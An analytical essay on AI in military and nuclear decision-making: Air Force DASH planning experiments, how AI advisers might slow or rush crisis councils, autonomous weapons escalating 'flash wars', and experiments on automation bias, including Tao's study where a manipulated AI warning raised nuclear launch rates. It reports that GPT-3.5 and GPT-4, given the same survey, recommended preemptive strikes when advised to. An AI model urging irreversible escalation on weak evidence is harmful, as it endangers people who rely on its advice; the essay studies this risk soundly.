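Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real networks are classified, so the crews worked with unfamiliar approximations of them.

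People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. Ohlund said the best AIs retained all of it, whereas people often forgot or misremembered parts under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its algorithm could use them. A crew might do better too with a briefing prepared as carefully. Still, crews in a real war would face unfamiliar problems, and a tool that stores every missile's range would be useful then.

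DASH-3 may have been easier for the software because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather. The organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 was a weapon that would fail in cloud, and DASH-3 may have contained few problems of that kind. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, or invented information, but a plan can still fail if the software reports a missile's range correctly and doesn't account for cloud.

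### Five hours of checking

The software produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, checking them would take five hours per problem and 100 hours for all 20.

In practice, no officer would read all 300 plans. The tools in DASH-2 ranked their recommendations according to the commander's intent, and often explained the ranking. An officer could start at the top and stop at the first valid plan. If 70 per cent of the plans are valid and their errors are unrelated, the officer would check 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 plans on average. At one minute per plan, this would take about 1.4 minutes, compared with 16 minutes to write plans by hand.

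However, the plans' errors may well be related. A tool that overlooks cloud in its first plan will probably overlook it in the second, and the officer may reject dozens of variations before reaching one that uses radar instead of infrared. Stopping at the first workable plan also means relying on the ranking, since a better plan could be ranked 200th. An officer who doesn't trust the ranking has to read further, which again adds to the time spent checking.

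A quick check saves time but lets more mistakes through. Suppose that 70 per cent of a tool's plans are valid, and that an officer checking them accepts every valid plan and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones. Of every 100 plans, the officer accepts 70 valid ones and 6 bad ones, so about 8 per cent of the accepted plans are bad. If a rushed check catches only half of the bad plans, the officer accepts 15 of them, and the bad share of accepted plans rises to about 18 per cent.

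Even after a careful check, a plan may have to wait for someone with the authority to approve it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that, according to Ohlund, an air battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for the general. A general who needs ten minutes for each decision can decide on six plans an hour. If AI lets the staff send twelve plans an hour instead of three, six will be waiting after the first hour. The last of those will not get a decision for another hour, by which time it may be out of date and need a new check.

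A follow-up experiment in May 2026 gives a rough idea of how much time remains after such delays. The organisers combined three tools into one sequence, which recommended possible actions against a target, matched weapons to those actions and built courses of action around the matches. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tool it completed five or six in the same time, or roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. This is one officer's account, and his team had also gained a week of practice. Ohlund later told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analysed.

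The reported gains vary with what the Air Force timed.

| Experiment | Measure | Gain over people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Speed of the staff's decision process | 7 times |
| DASH-2 (Ohlund) | Speed of recommendations | 16 times |
| DASH-2 (Claude) | Time to produce a set of plans | 120 times |
| DASH-2 (Claude) | Plans produced per minute | 400 times |
| DASH-3 | Time to produce plans | More than 19 times |
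| May 2026 follow-up | Tasks completed in about an hour | 5 or 6 times |

The largest gains are for producing plans. The two measures that seem to include more of the human work, in DASH-1 and the follow-up, show smaller gains of five to seven times. The time people spend checking and deciding could explain the difference, but the experiments used different tasks, so the table can't prove it. A fivefold gain would still be very useful to a crew with many targets and little time.

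The Air Force held another DASH experiment in July 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or viability rates for it. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require operators to weigh trade-offs. Such problems are closer to those a government council faces, and a quick plan is less useful for them. No one can check whether a blockade is worth a war in the way an officer can check whether a missile will reach its target.

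### Why AI might slow a council down

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop where technology and regional experts discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh had expected AI to speed up decisions, at least in part, since it can collect and summarise information faster than people. The discussion suggested several ways it could instead slow them down.

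An AI adviser's output gives a council more to examine. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered experts a hypothetical assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences, the experts immediately asked how it worked. They wanted to understand its reasons before relying on it, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. The assistant's advice became one more opinion to discuss, and the council would have to spend time deciding how far to trust it.

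The adversary's AI can also cause delay. The workshop considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to find out whether the video was genuine while the public and Congress demanded a tougher response, and those demands might continue after officials showed it was fake. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect this to slow the council down. It could also rush the council if leaders feel they must respond before the analysts have finished.

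The experts had similar trouble when told that China had let an AI system make decisions without a human. They couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had made a particular move, so they couldn't tell what Beijing meant by it. An aggressive move might be a deliberate signal or a software error, and trying to find out which would take time. Responding without finding out would also be dangerous. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved.

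A slower council might lose the initiative to its opponent, but it might also decide better if it uses the extra time to question its assumptions or consider an option nobody had raised. Chivvis and Kavanagh think this could counter groupthink, the tendency of a group to agree without examining the alternatives.

They also describe how AI could make a council agree sooner. If members trust the system too much, they may all adopt its view, especially when time is short, and even experienced experts may hesitate to object. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table.

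The effect on pace depends largely on how much council members trust the system. Members who trust it too little spend the crisis asking how it works, while those who trust it too much may stop checking its advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend that officials gain experience with such systems before a crisis, which moves part of the checking to a time when delay matters little. A council that already knows how often a system has been wrong about Chinese intentions doesn't need to ask during a blockade, although it still has to check whether the advice fits that blockade.

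Training may not remove disputes between departments. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to develop the most capable systems, which would give them more influence over decisions. If the Defense Department owned the assistant, State Department officials might reasonably want to examine its assumptions before accepting a military recommendation, even if they had used the system for years.

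The workshop makes it plausible that AI can slow a council down, but it can't show how often or by how much. It had no comparison group without an AI assistant, and because the assistant was hypothetical, the experts had no track record to judge it by. People who attend a workshop about AI are also likely to ask questions about AI. Real officials might ask fewer after months of using a system, or when a decision is due in ten minutes.

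How much time an AI planner saves a council depends on how long the council would otherwise wait for plans. In the George Mason University game, discussion took up most of each turn, so an assistant that wrote a plan in eight seconds would have saved little of that time. It would help more if a council had to wait an hour for the Pentagon to work out whether a convoy was feasible.

If the deadline is fixed, faster planning leaves more time to consider the plan rather than leading to an earlier decision. Suppose China will board a merchant ship in an hour, and writing a plan to protect it takes 40 minutes. The council then has 20 minutes to check and discuss the plan. If a tool writes it in one minute, the council has 59. The extra time helps if officials spend it on the decision instead of asking for more plans. A nuclear warning is a harder case because the incoming missiles set the deadline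 and may leave only minutes for planning, checking and discussion combined.

### Weapons that act before people can

Speed is most dangerous when neither side has time to reconsider. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. These systems could act without waiting for a person, so the game was not about AI advisers.

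Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used the settings to signal resolve and commitment. A player who lets a weapon respond by itself has made part of the decision before knowing what will trigger the weapon. Nobody has to check or decide anything at the time, which makes the threat more convincing but leaves no pause in which to notice a mistake. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially de-escalatory ones, so a weapon might keep responding to an opponent who is trying to stop.

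Automated systems could escalate a conflict before leaders have time to intervene. In an invented example, leaders need 30 minutes to learn of an incident, agree on a message and get it to the other side. Human crews who take 16 minutes to answer each attack could answer once before the message arrives, while automated systems that answer every two minutes could do so about 15 times. CSIS mentions warnings of such "flash wars" in its discussion of earlier research.

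RAND calls its report exploratory, and its evidence on speed comes from one wargame. That evidence shows that people can lose control of a confrontation this way, but not how likely it is. The report recommends further wargames with other scenarios.

An AI adviser leaves the decision to people, so it doesn't by itself remove the pause for human judgment. But a headquarters under pressure could make that pause too short to be useful. For example, it might let the AI's plan take effect unless an officer objects within 20 seconds. If checking the plan takes a minute, the officer has to guess whether to object.

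## Following an AI warning that is wrong

An officer who has no time to check a machine's output must either follow it or refuse it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the best-known refusal. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunbeams passing through clouds for five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He decided not to report an attack and was later reprimanded for breaking protocol.

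Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who want to keep a "human in the loop" of nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But the safeguard works only if that person overrules the machine when it is wrong. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that advances in AI could change how officers receive and verify a warning.

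*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary by Tao on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. The work was his honours thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile from IAPS, the think tank where he became a fellow. The summary is undated but cites papers from 2024.

### Five crises, 105 seconds each

Participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. After each one, they estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and decided whether to strike first. They had 25 early-warning indicators to go on. An indicator might show nothing abnormal, or it might show a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean the enemy had switched to secure channels before attacking. Participants had 105 seconds per crisis, which left at most about four seconds per indicator.

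The first four crises came in random order, and after each one the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group worked without AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data but which Tao had manipulated. For the "Robust AI" group, the assessment roughly agreed with the outcome all four times. For the "Brittle AI" group, it was right three times but gave a clearly unreasonable warning in one low-risk crisis.

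In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked calm, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive nuclear strike.

| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |
| AI right four times | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI wrong once | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |

Tao's summary gives only the percentages. The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that match all three percentages and add up to 113. They also reproduce the p-value of 0.967 that he reports for the difference between the "no AI" and "AI wrong once" groups.

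### How much eleven launches can show

With an AI that had always been right, the launch rate was about 23 points higher than without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

(0.314 − 0.088) ± 1.96 × √(0.314 × 0.686 / 35 + 0.088 × 0.912 / 34) = 0.23 ± 0.18

or roughly 5 to 41 points. Tao describes the increase as more than threefold, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 12.

A standard chi-square test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, and if two of the eleven people who launched had not done so, the result would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level. When Tao compared people with language models, he used a stricter threshold of about 0.017 to allow for multiple comparisons. The main result would narrowly miss that threshold, although the stricter threshold is arguably unnecessary for a prediction made in advance.

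More than two-thirds of the people with the reliable AI still refused to strike. But the launch rate may understate the AI's influence, since their estimates of the risk of attack also rose significantly. Across all five crises, participants became more likely than not to launch once they put that risk at about 61 per cent, and the AI's estimate of 67 per cent was only just above that.

Suppose someone reads the calm indicators as a 20 per cent chance of attack and gives the AI's estimate half the weight. They end up at about 44 per cent and don't launch, although the AI has more than doubled their estimate. To reach 61 per cent, they would have to give the AI a weight of 0.87:

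(61 − 20) / (67 − 20) = 0.87

So those who launched because of the AI either adopted its estimate almost completely or simply obeyed its recommendation. If an AI gave a 95 per cent chance of attack, the same person would need to give its estimate a weight of only 0.55 to decide to launch, unless such an extreme figure made them suspicious.

Tao also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each group. Neither model struck in the fifth crisis when it had no AI advice, but GPT-3.5 struck in nine runs and GPT-4 in four when the reliable AI advised them.

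### What people may learn from one failure

Tao's explanation is that correct outputs build trust, and people who trust the AI stop weighing the evidence for themselves. After a visible failure, they lose that trust and go back to checking the indicators. Earlier research on automation fits the first half of this account. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. By this logic, Petrov may have been lucky that his system was new, because he had not yet had years to grow to trust it.

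The size of the change after one failure needs more explanation. A simple way to estimate an adviser's reliability from a short record is Laplace's rule of succession:

(correct answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

An AI that has been right four times out of four scores 5/6, or 83 per cent, while one that has been right three times out of four scores 4/6, or 67 per cent. Although this fall is modest, the extra launches disappeared almost entirely.

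People may have overreacted, as in the research of Dietvorst and his co-authors on algorithm aversion, or they may have responded sensibly to the kind of mistake they had seen. The AI had already exaggerated the danger in one low-risk crisis, and it did so again in the fifth crisis. Someone who remembered the first false alarm had a good reason to ignore the second, even if they still trusted the AI in general.

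In that case, the protection may not extend to other mistakes. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Tao tested only errors of commission. An officer who has learned to doubt alarms might still believe an AI that reports nothing unusual while the indicators point to an attack.

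The failure could also have made people distrust the AI in general. In the fifth crisis, someone who read the indicators carefully and someone who ignored the AI on principle would both hold fire, so the results can't distinguish between them. Doing so would require another crisis in which the AI detects a real danger that most people miss.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can also lead to deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

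The evidence that seeing the AI fail protects people is also less precise than a p-value of 0.967 may suggest. The launch rate in the failure group was 22 points lower than in the group whose AI had always been right, with an interval of about 5 to 40 points. It was practically the same as in the group without AI, but the interval for that difference runs about 13 points in either direction. So the AI could still have more than doubled the launch rate among people who had seen it fail. Narrowing this second interval to 5 points either way would take about 250 people per group.

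### From a survey to a warning centre

Tao recommends training operators with simulated failures. His experiment makes this worth trying, but participants saw the failure only minutes before the final crisis, and they believed the AI had really failed. Officers in a drill would know that the instructors had staged the mistake, and might conclude that the real system doesn't make such mistakes. Replaying errors the system had actually made might work better.

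Real warning systems also build up their record differently, because almost every day passes without a nuclear attack. A system can be right for years by reporting no attack. For example, a hypothetical system might make 10,000 checks, with an attack under way during one of them. It detects the attack but also gives ten false alarms. The system is right in 99.9 per cent of its checks, but ten of its eleven alarms are false, so an officer can't use its overall accuracy to judge whether an alarm is real.

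The lack of past nuclear wars also makes AI harder to train. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Breaking Defense in January 2025 that AI systems perform poorly in situations outside their training data, and that he would expect one to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis. Language models have become far more capable since then, but they still have no record of real nuclear wars to learn from. A system could be tested on simulated attacks, but the results would be informative only to the extent that the simulations resembled real attacks.

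Tao also recommends that governments keep different AI systems separate instead of feeding the output of one into another. Suppose each of three systems gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet situations. If their errors are independent, all three will give a false alarm in about one in 8,000 quiet situations (0.05³). If the second and third systems repeat the first, all three will do so in one in 20. An officer who sees three matching alarms may not know which case applies. Separation helps less if the systems learned from similar data, so Tao recommends that developers train them differently.

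### The objections, and how Tao answers them

The thesis is unpublished, although Tao posted the full manuscript and said he might seek publication. Steven Sloman and Reid Pauly, a co-author of *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, advised him. Their supervision is some check on the work, though it isn't peer review. Tao also promised to release the materials, so other researchers could repeat the experiment cheaply.

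Tao concedes that no group received advice from a person, so "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the effect. The failure group doesn't settle this, because a human analyst who had raised a false alarm would probably lose trust too. Tao suggests adding a group with human advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* has such a group, but its participants identified military targets rather than deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike.

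The participants were also very different from the people who would handle a real warning. Their average age was 27, and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 7 per cent claimed expertise in nuclear security, and 9 per cent had a connection to the military. Another 14 per cent had expertise in AI, which may affect how much they rely on it. Tao agrees that the sample is unrepresentative and adds that senior officials may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. This reluctance could lower the launch rate in all three groups without making officials less likely to believe the AI.

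Tao concludes that the true effect could be larger or smaller than the one he measured. People may rely on an AI to save effort, and he argues that they would be more vigilant if millions of lives were at stake. But stress and time pressure make it harder to think independently. A real system might also process thousands of indicators that no one could check, and an officer who had seen it work correctly for years might trust it more.

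*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports later experiments that give some evidence about stakes, though not nuclear ones. The researchers gave 3,132 participants difficult questions, which they chose because the AI's advice on them was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without AI and nearly twice as confident.

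When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI. This supports the view that higher stakes would reduce the AI's influence without removing it. But a small financial penalty is hardly comparable to a nuclear war, and a quiz doesn't produce the fear that might make people follow the AI more.

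Participants in the experiment on nuclear warnings could only strike or not strike, whereas real officials could also ask for more information or put their forces on alert. Tao describes how an alert could itself be dangerous, because the other side might see it as hostile and respond in kind, which would seem to confirm the AI's warning. Some of the 24 people who had the reliable AI and didn't strike might have chosen an alert if they could have.

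The launch rate also depends on how a crisis is described. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, who had no AI adviser. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of US troops rose. Those appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. An AI briefing with no false statements could therefore raise support for a strike by choosing which death tolls to compare.

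### Threats from an automated system

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have also studied people's reactions to automation in nuclear crises, but the automation belongs to the adversary. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), they asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin keeps the final decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detect such a response.

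In the first study, 800 members of the public put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 points higher when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. The researchers then repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, without a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. In a third version, 117 Members of Parliament each read both the automated and the non-automated threat. All three studies provide some evidence that automation makes threats more credible or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence somewhat inconsistent.

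*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that members of the public thought an accidental launch was more likely if the system was automated, while MPs did not. So people can be aware that automated systems make mistakes when the system is Russian and aimed at them. This doesn't show that they would doubt their own side's AI if it warned of an attack, because nobody in these studies received advice from an AI.

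### Believing the machine when it agrees

At a European Leadership Network workshop, participants received AI outputs during a simulated nuclear crisis. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that they trusted the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it didn't. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking."

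The participants came from the network's group for younger leaders and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, and the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions. In the third, an AI-based tool also flagged points where bias might enter the discussion, but did not recommend decisions.

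Every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any change from one round to the next. Pogrebna and Paul don't give the number of participants or a measure of how their decisions changed. Much of the evidence is participants' thoughts about how real leaders might behave, so the workshop is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

Selective trust may be compatible with Tao's result, in which a third of the group followed the AI even though it contradicted the indicators. His participants had less than two minutes with an unfamiliar crisis and may not have formed a firm view to defend. Pogrebna and Paul mention that people who are unsure of themselves may use the AI as a crutch, which would fit both findings.

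If officials trust AI selectively, their existing fears could determine which false outputs are dangerous. Workshop participants expected leaders to worry more about missing a real attack than about overreacting to a false alarm. A leader who already expects an attack might therefore accept a false warning immediately but dismiss an AI's correct report that nothing is happening. In calmer times, false reassurance may be the greater danger. One participant noted that an AI's low estimate of the chance of conflict could encourage leaders to take more risks.

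Slovic and Lin (2026) similarly argue, in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots and overwhelming leaders with information. A version of Tao's experiment could test part of this by giving some participants a briefing that leads them to expect an attack before they see the AI's warning. It could also test whether a written reminder about bias protects participants as well as having seen an earlier failure. A reminder would be much easier to add to a real system, but people under pressure may find it easier to ignore than a mistake they have seen themselves.

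## Who follows AI advice and who overrides it

In Tao's experiment the AI's warning was false, so everyone who followed it made a mistake. Most advisers are right some of the time, so people can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. To find out who makes which mistake, researchers can ask people for their own answer, show them the adviser's, and let them choose again. When the two answers differ, appropriate reliance means switching if the adviser is right and keeping one's own answer if the adviser is wrong.

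Two studies use this design to test how well people tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. In a third, military personnel decide whether to approve strikes. In all three, people make single decisions alone, unlike a council handling a crisis.

### What a switch can show

Suppose three groups of officers each disagree with an AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 60 of those cases.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right (of 60) | Switched when the AI was wrong (of 40) | Switching rate | Good decisions (of 100) |
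|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 3 | 60% | 94 |
| B | 36 | 24 | 60% | 52 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 20% | 44 |

Groups A and B switch equally often, but A can nearly always tell good advice from bad, while B accepts 60 per cent of good and bad advice alike. Group C switches least, but it makes the fewest good decisions because it rejects 48 correct answers.

The switching rate combines two separate rates:

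switching rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The adviser is right in 60% of its disagreements with each group. Group A accepts 95% of the right advice and 7.5% of the wrong advice, while group B accepts 60% of both. Both groups therefore switch to the adviser's answer in 60% of disagreements (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 for group A, and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 for group B). Because a high switching rate doesn't prove automation bias, researchers have to measure how often people accept right and wrong advice separately. They also have to exclude cases in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start, since no switch was possible.

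### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined whether people's background in AI affects how they use its advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The study appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft, and some features were partly or completely hidden. After each first answer, they usually received advice and could then change their answer.

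Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, in otherwise identical wording. They told some participants that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others that it was still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was correct, which made nine conditions, including one without advice. If the conditions were equally common, the adviser was right half the time, no better than guessing between two answers, and its description did not reveal this.

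A skilled participant therefore had good reason to switch rarely. Someone who identifies 80 per cent of aircraft correctly will disagree with a correct adviser in 10 per cent of rounds (0.2 × 0.5) and with a mistaken one in 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so the adviser is wrong in four out of five disagreements.

Participants changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so participants may have switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

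People showed no general preference for human or AI advisers. They followed the human more often when the advisers were described as extensively tested, but the AI more often when the advisers were described as still in testing. Describing an adviser as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to how much the algorithm had been tested.

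### A small bend in the curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it appropriately. Their index of AI background combined familiarity with AI, knowledge of it (tested with two quiz questions), and experience with programming and AI applications. The table shows their estimates of how often people switched to the AI's answer, with other characteristics held at their averages.

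| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people with the least background are slightly averse to algorithms, those who know a little more show automation bias, and reliance levels off among those who know the most.

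The rise is only five points on the combined index, and the fall depends on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Compared with someone who has no AI background, the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds) change by

1.289x − 1.547x²

where x is the person's score. If switching starts at 20 per cent, this equation gives a peak of 25 per cent at a score of 0.42, and 16 per cent at a score of 1. But the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the equation gives about 19 per cent. So the 16 per cent appears to describe a person more knowledgeable than anyone in the survey, and the most knowledgeable actual participants switched about as often as those with no background at all.

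Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless describe one end of the curve as averse and the other as balanced, a distinction the switching rate can't support. Their appendix has better evidence. For participants who had done badly in practice, it compares switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent among people with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people use its advice, although the upper figure again comes from a small group.

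Skill at the task made about as much difference as AI background. Participants who got all five practice aircraft wrong later switched to the AI's answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. The skilled participants followed an extensively tested AI about 20 per cent of the time and an AI still in testing about 16 per cent. Confidence in their own ability made them more sceptical of the AI but not of an extensively tested human analyst, whom they followed about 24 per cent of the time, as often as everyone else did.

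### West Point cadets on the same task

Horowitz and Kahn later repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents the results for 236 cadets who took the test in May 2025, all enrolled in a compulsory course on international relations. The course director invited 529 cadets and offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points for finishing the survey.

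For comparison, the researchers selected the 702 people from the original 9,000 who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They matched the cadets in age and education, but they came from nine countries, 57 per cent were women (compared with 28 per cent of the cadets), and they had answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, so the researchers argue that this gap doesn't matter, but people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed since 2022.

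The cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds and the public sample in 11.6 per cent, according to the paper's text, which also breaks these figures down by type of adviser. The paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both pairs of figures, the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Public sample who switched |
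|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither the cadets nor the public sample responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers. There is therefore no sign of algorithm aversion in these rates, if the term means discounting a machine more than an equally good human. The cadets were influenced by how much testing the adviser had undergone, but the public sample hardly was. Giving a tested adviser more weight normally makes sense, but it didn't help in this experiment because the tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

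The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public sample did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and AI background.

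In the statistical model behind these estimates, a cadet's odds of making this mistake are about 0.39 times those of a member of the public. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the cadets' advantage could be anywhere from fairly modest to very large.

### When agreement counts as rejection

The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups. But this result probably comes from how they coded the answers, because they counted advice as followed only when participants changed their answer. If a cadet identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer, the round appears to count as a rejection of correct advice.

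The cadets' results cover 516 rounds. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet. The AI would have been right in about half of the 516 rounds, or roughly 258. The researchers counted 229 cases of algorithm aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten.

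That is hard to believe, because the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. At that rate, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 60 of the 258 rounds. Even if they had guessed every time, they would have been wrong in about 129. So the cadet and the AI must have agreed in many of the 229 rounds.

The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. But if a person and the AI already agreed, there was no advice to reject. To measure how often cadets reject good advice, the researchers would have to count only the rounds in which the cadet was wrong and the AI was right.

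The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, because each counted case of automation bias is a real switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The gap between the groups may be larger than the raw rates show. Participants who had already misidentified the aircraft could not make that switch when the AI gave the same wrong answer, and there were probably more of them in the public sample, which identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. If practice scores are a fair guide, cadets who had a right answer switched to a wrong one on the AI's advice about 11 per cent of the time (8.3 / 0.77), and members of the public did so about 35 per cent of the time (18.2 / 0.52).

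### Whether training protected the cadets

A practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, even though participants had unlimited time and feedback. Some may not have understood the task or made much effort. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer, so switching may have been reasonable for them.

However, the model comparing the two groups also adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and the gap stayed at about ten percentage points. Neither factor significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, whereas both affected switching in the earlier study. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and the model could detect only a steady rise or fall with AI background, not a curve. Still, the cadets' higher AI knowledge scores don't by themselves explain why they made fewer mistakes.

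The cadets' training may explain why they were more careful. West Point teaches all cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Defense One (2026) links the theme to the arrival of language models such as ChatGPT and writes that this and other efforts "seemed to work". The researchers say they can't prove that training caused the difference. Every cadet attended the same academy, so there was no untrained group of cadets to compare them with. People who choose a military career and win a place at West Point may also have been more careful to begin with. An academy could test the effect of training by randomly choosing half of a class to receive it before the aircraft task and training the other half afterwards.

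The cadets' attitudes suggest they had thought about AI's limits. They were more likely than the public sample to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. In the public sample, people who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

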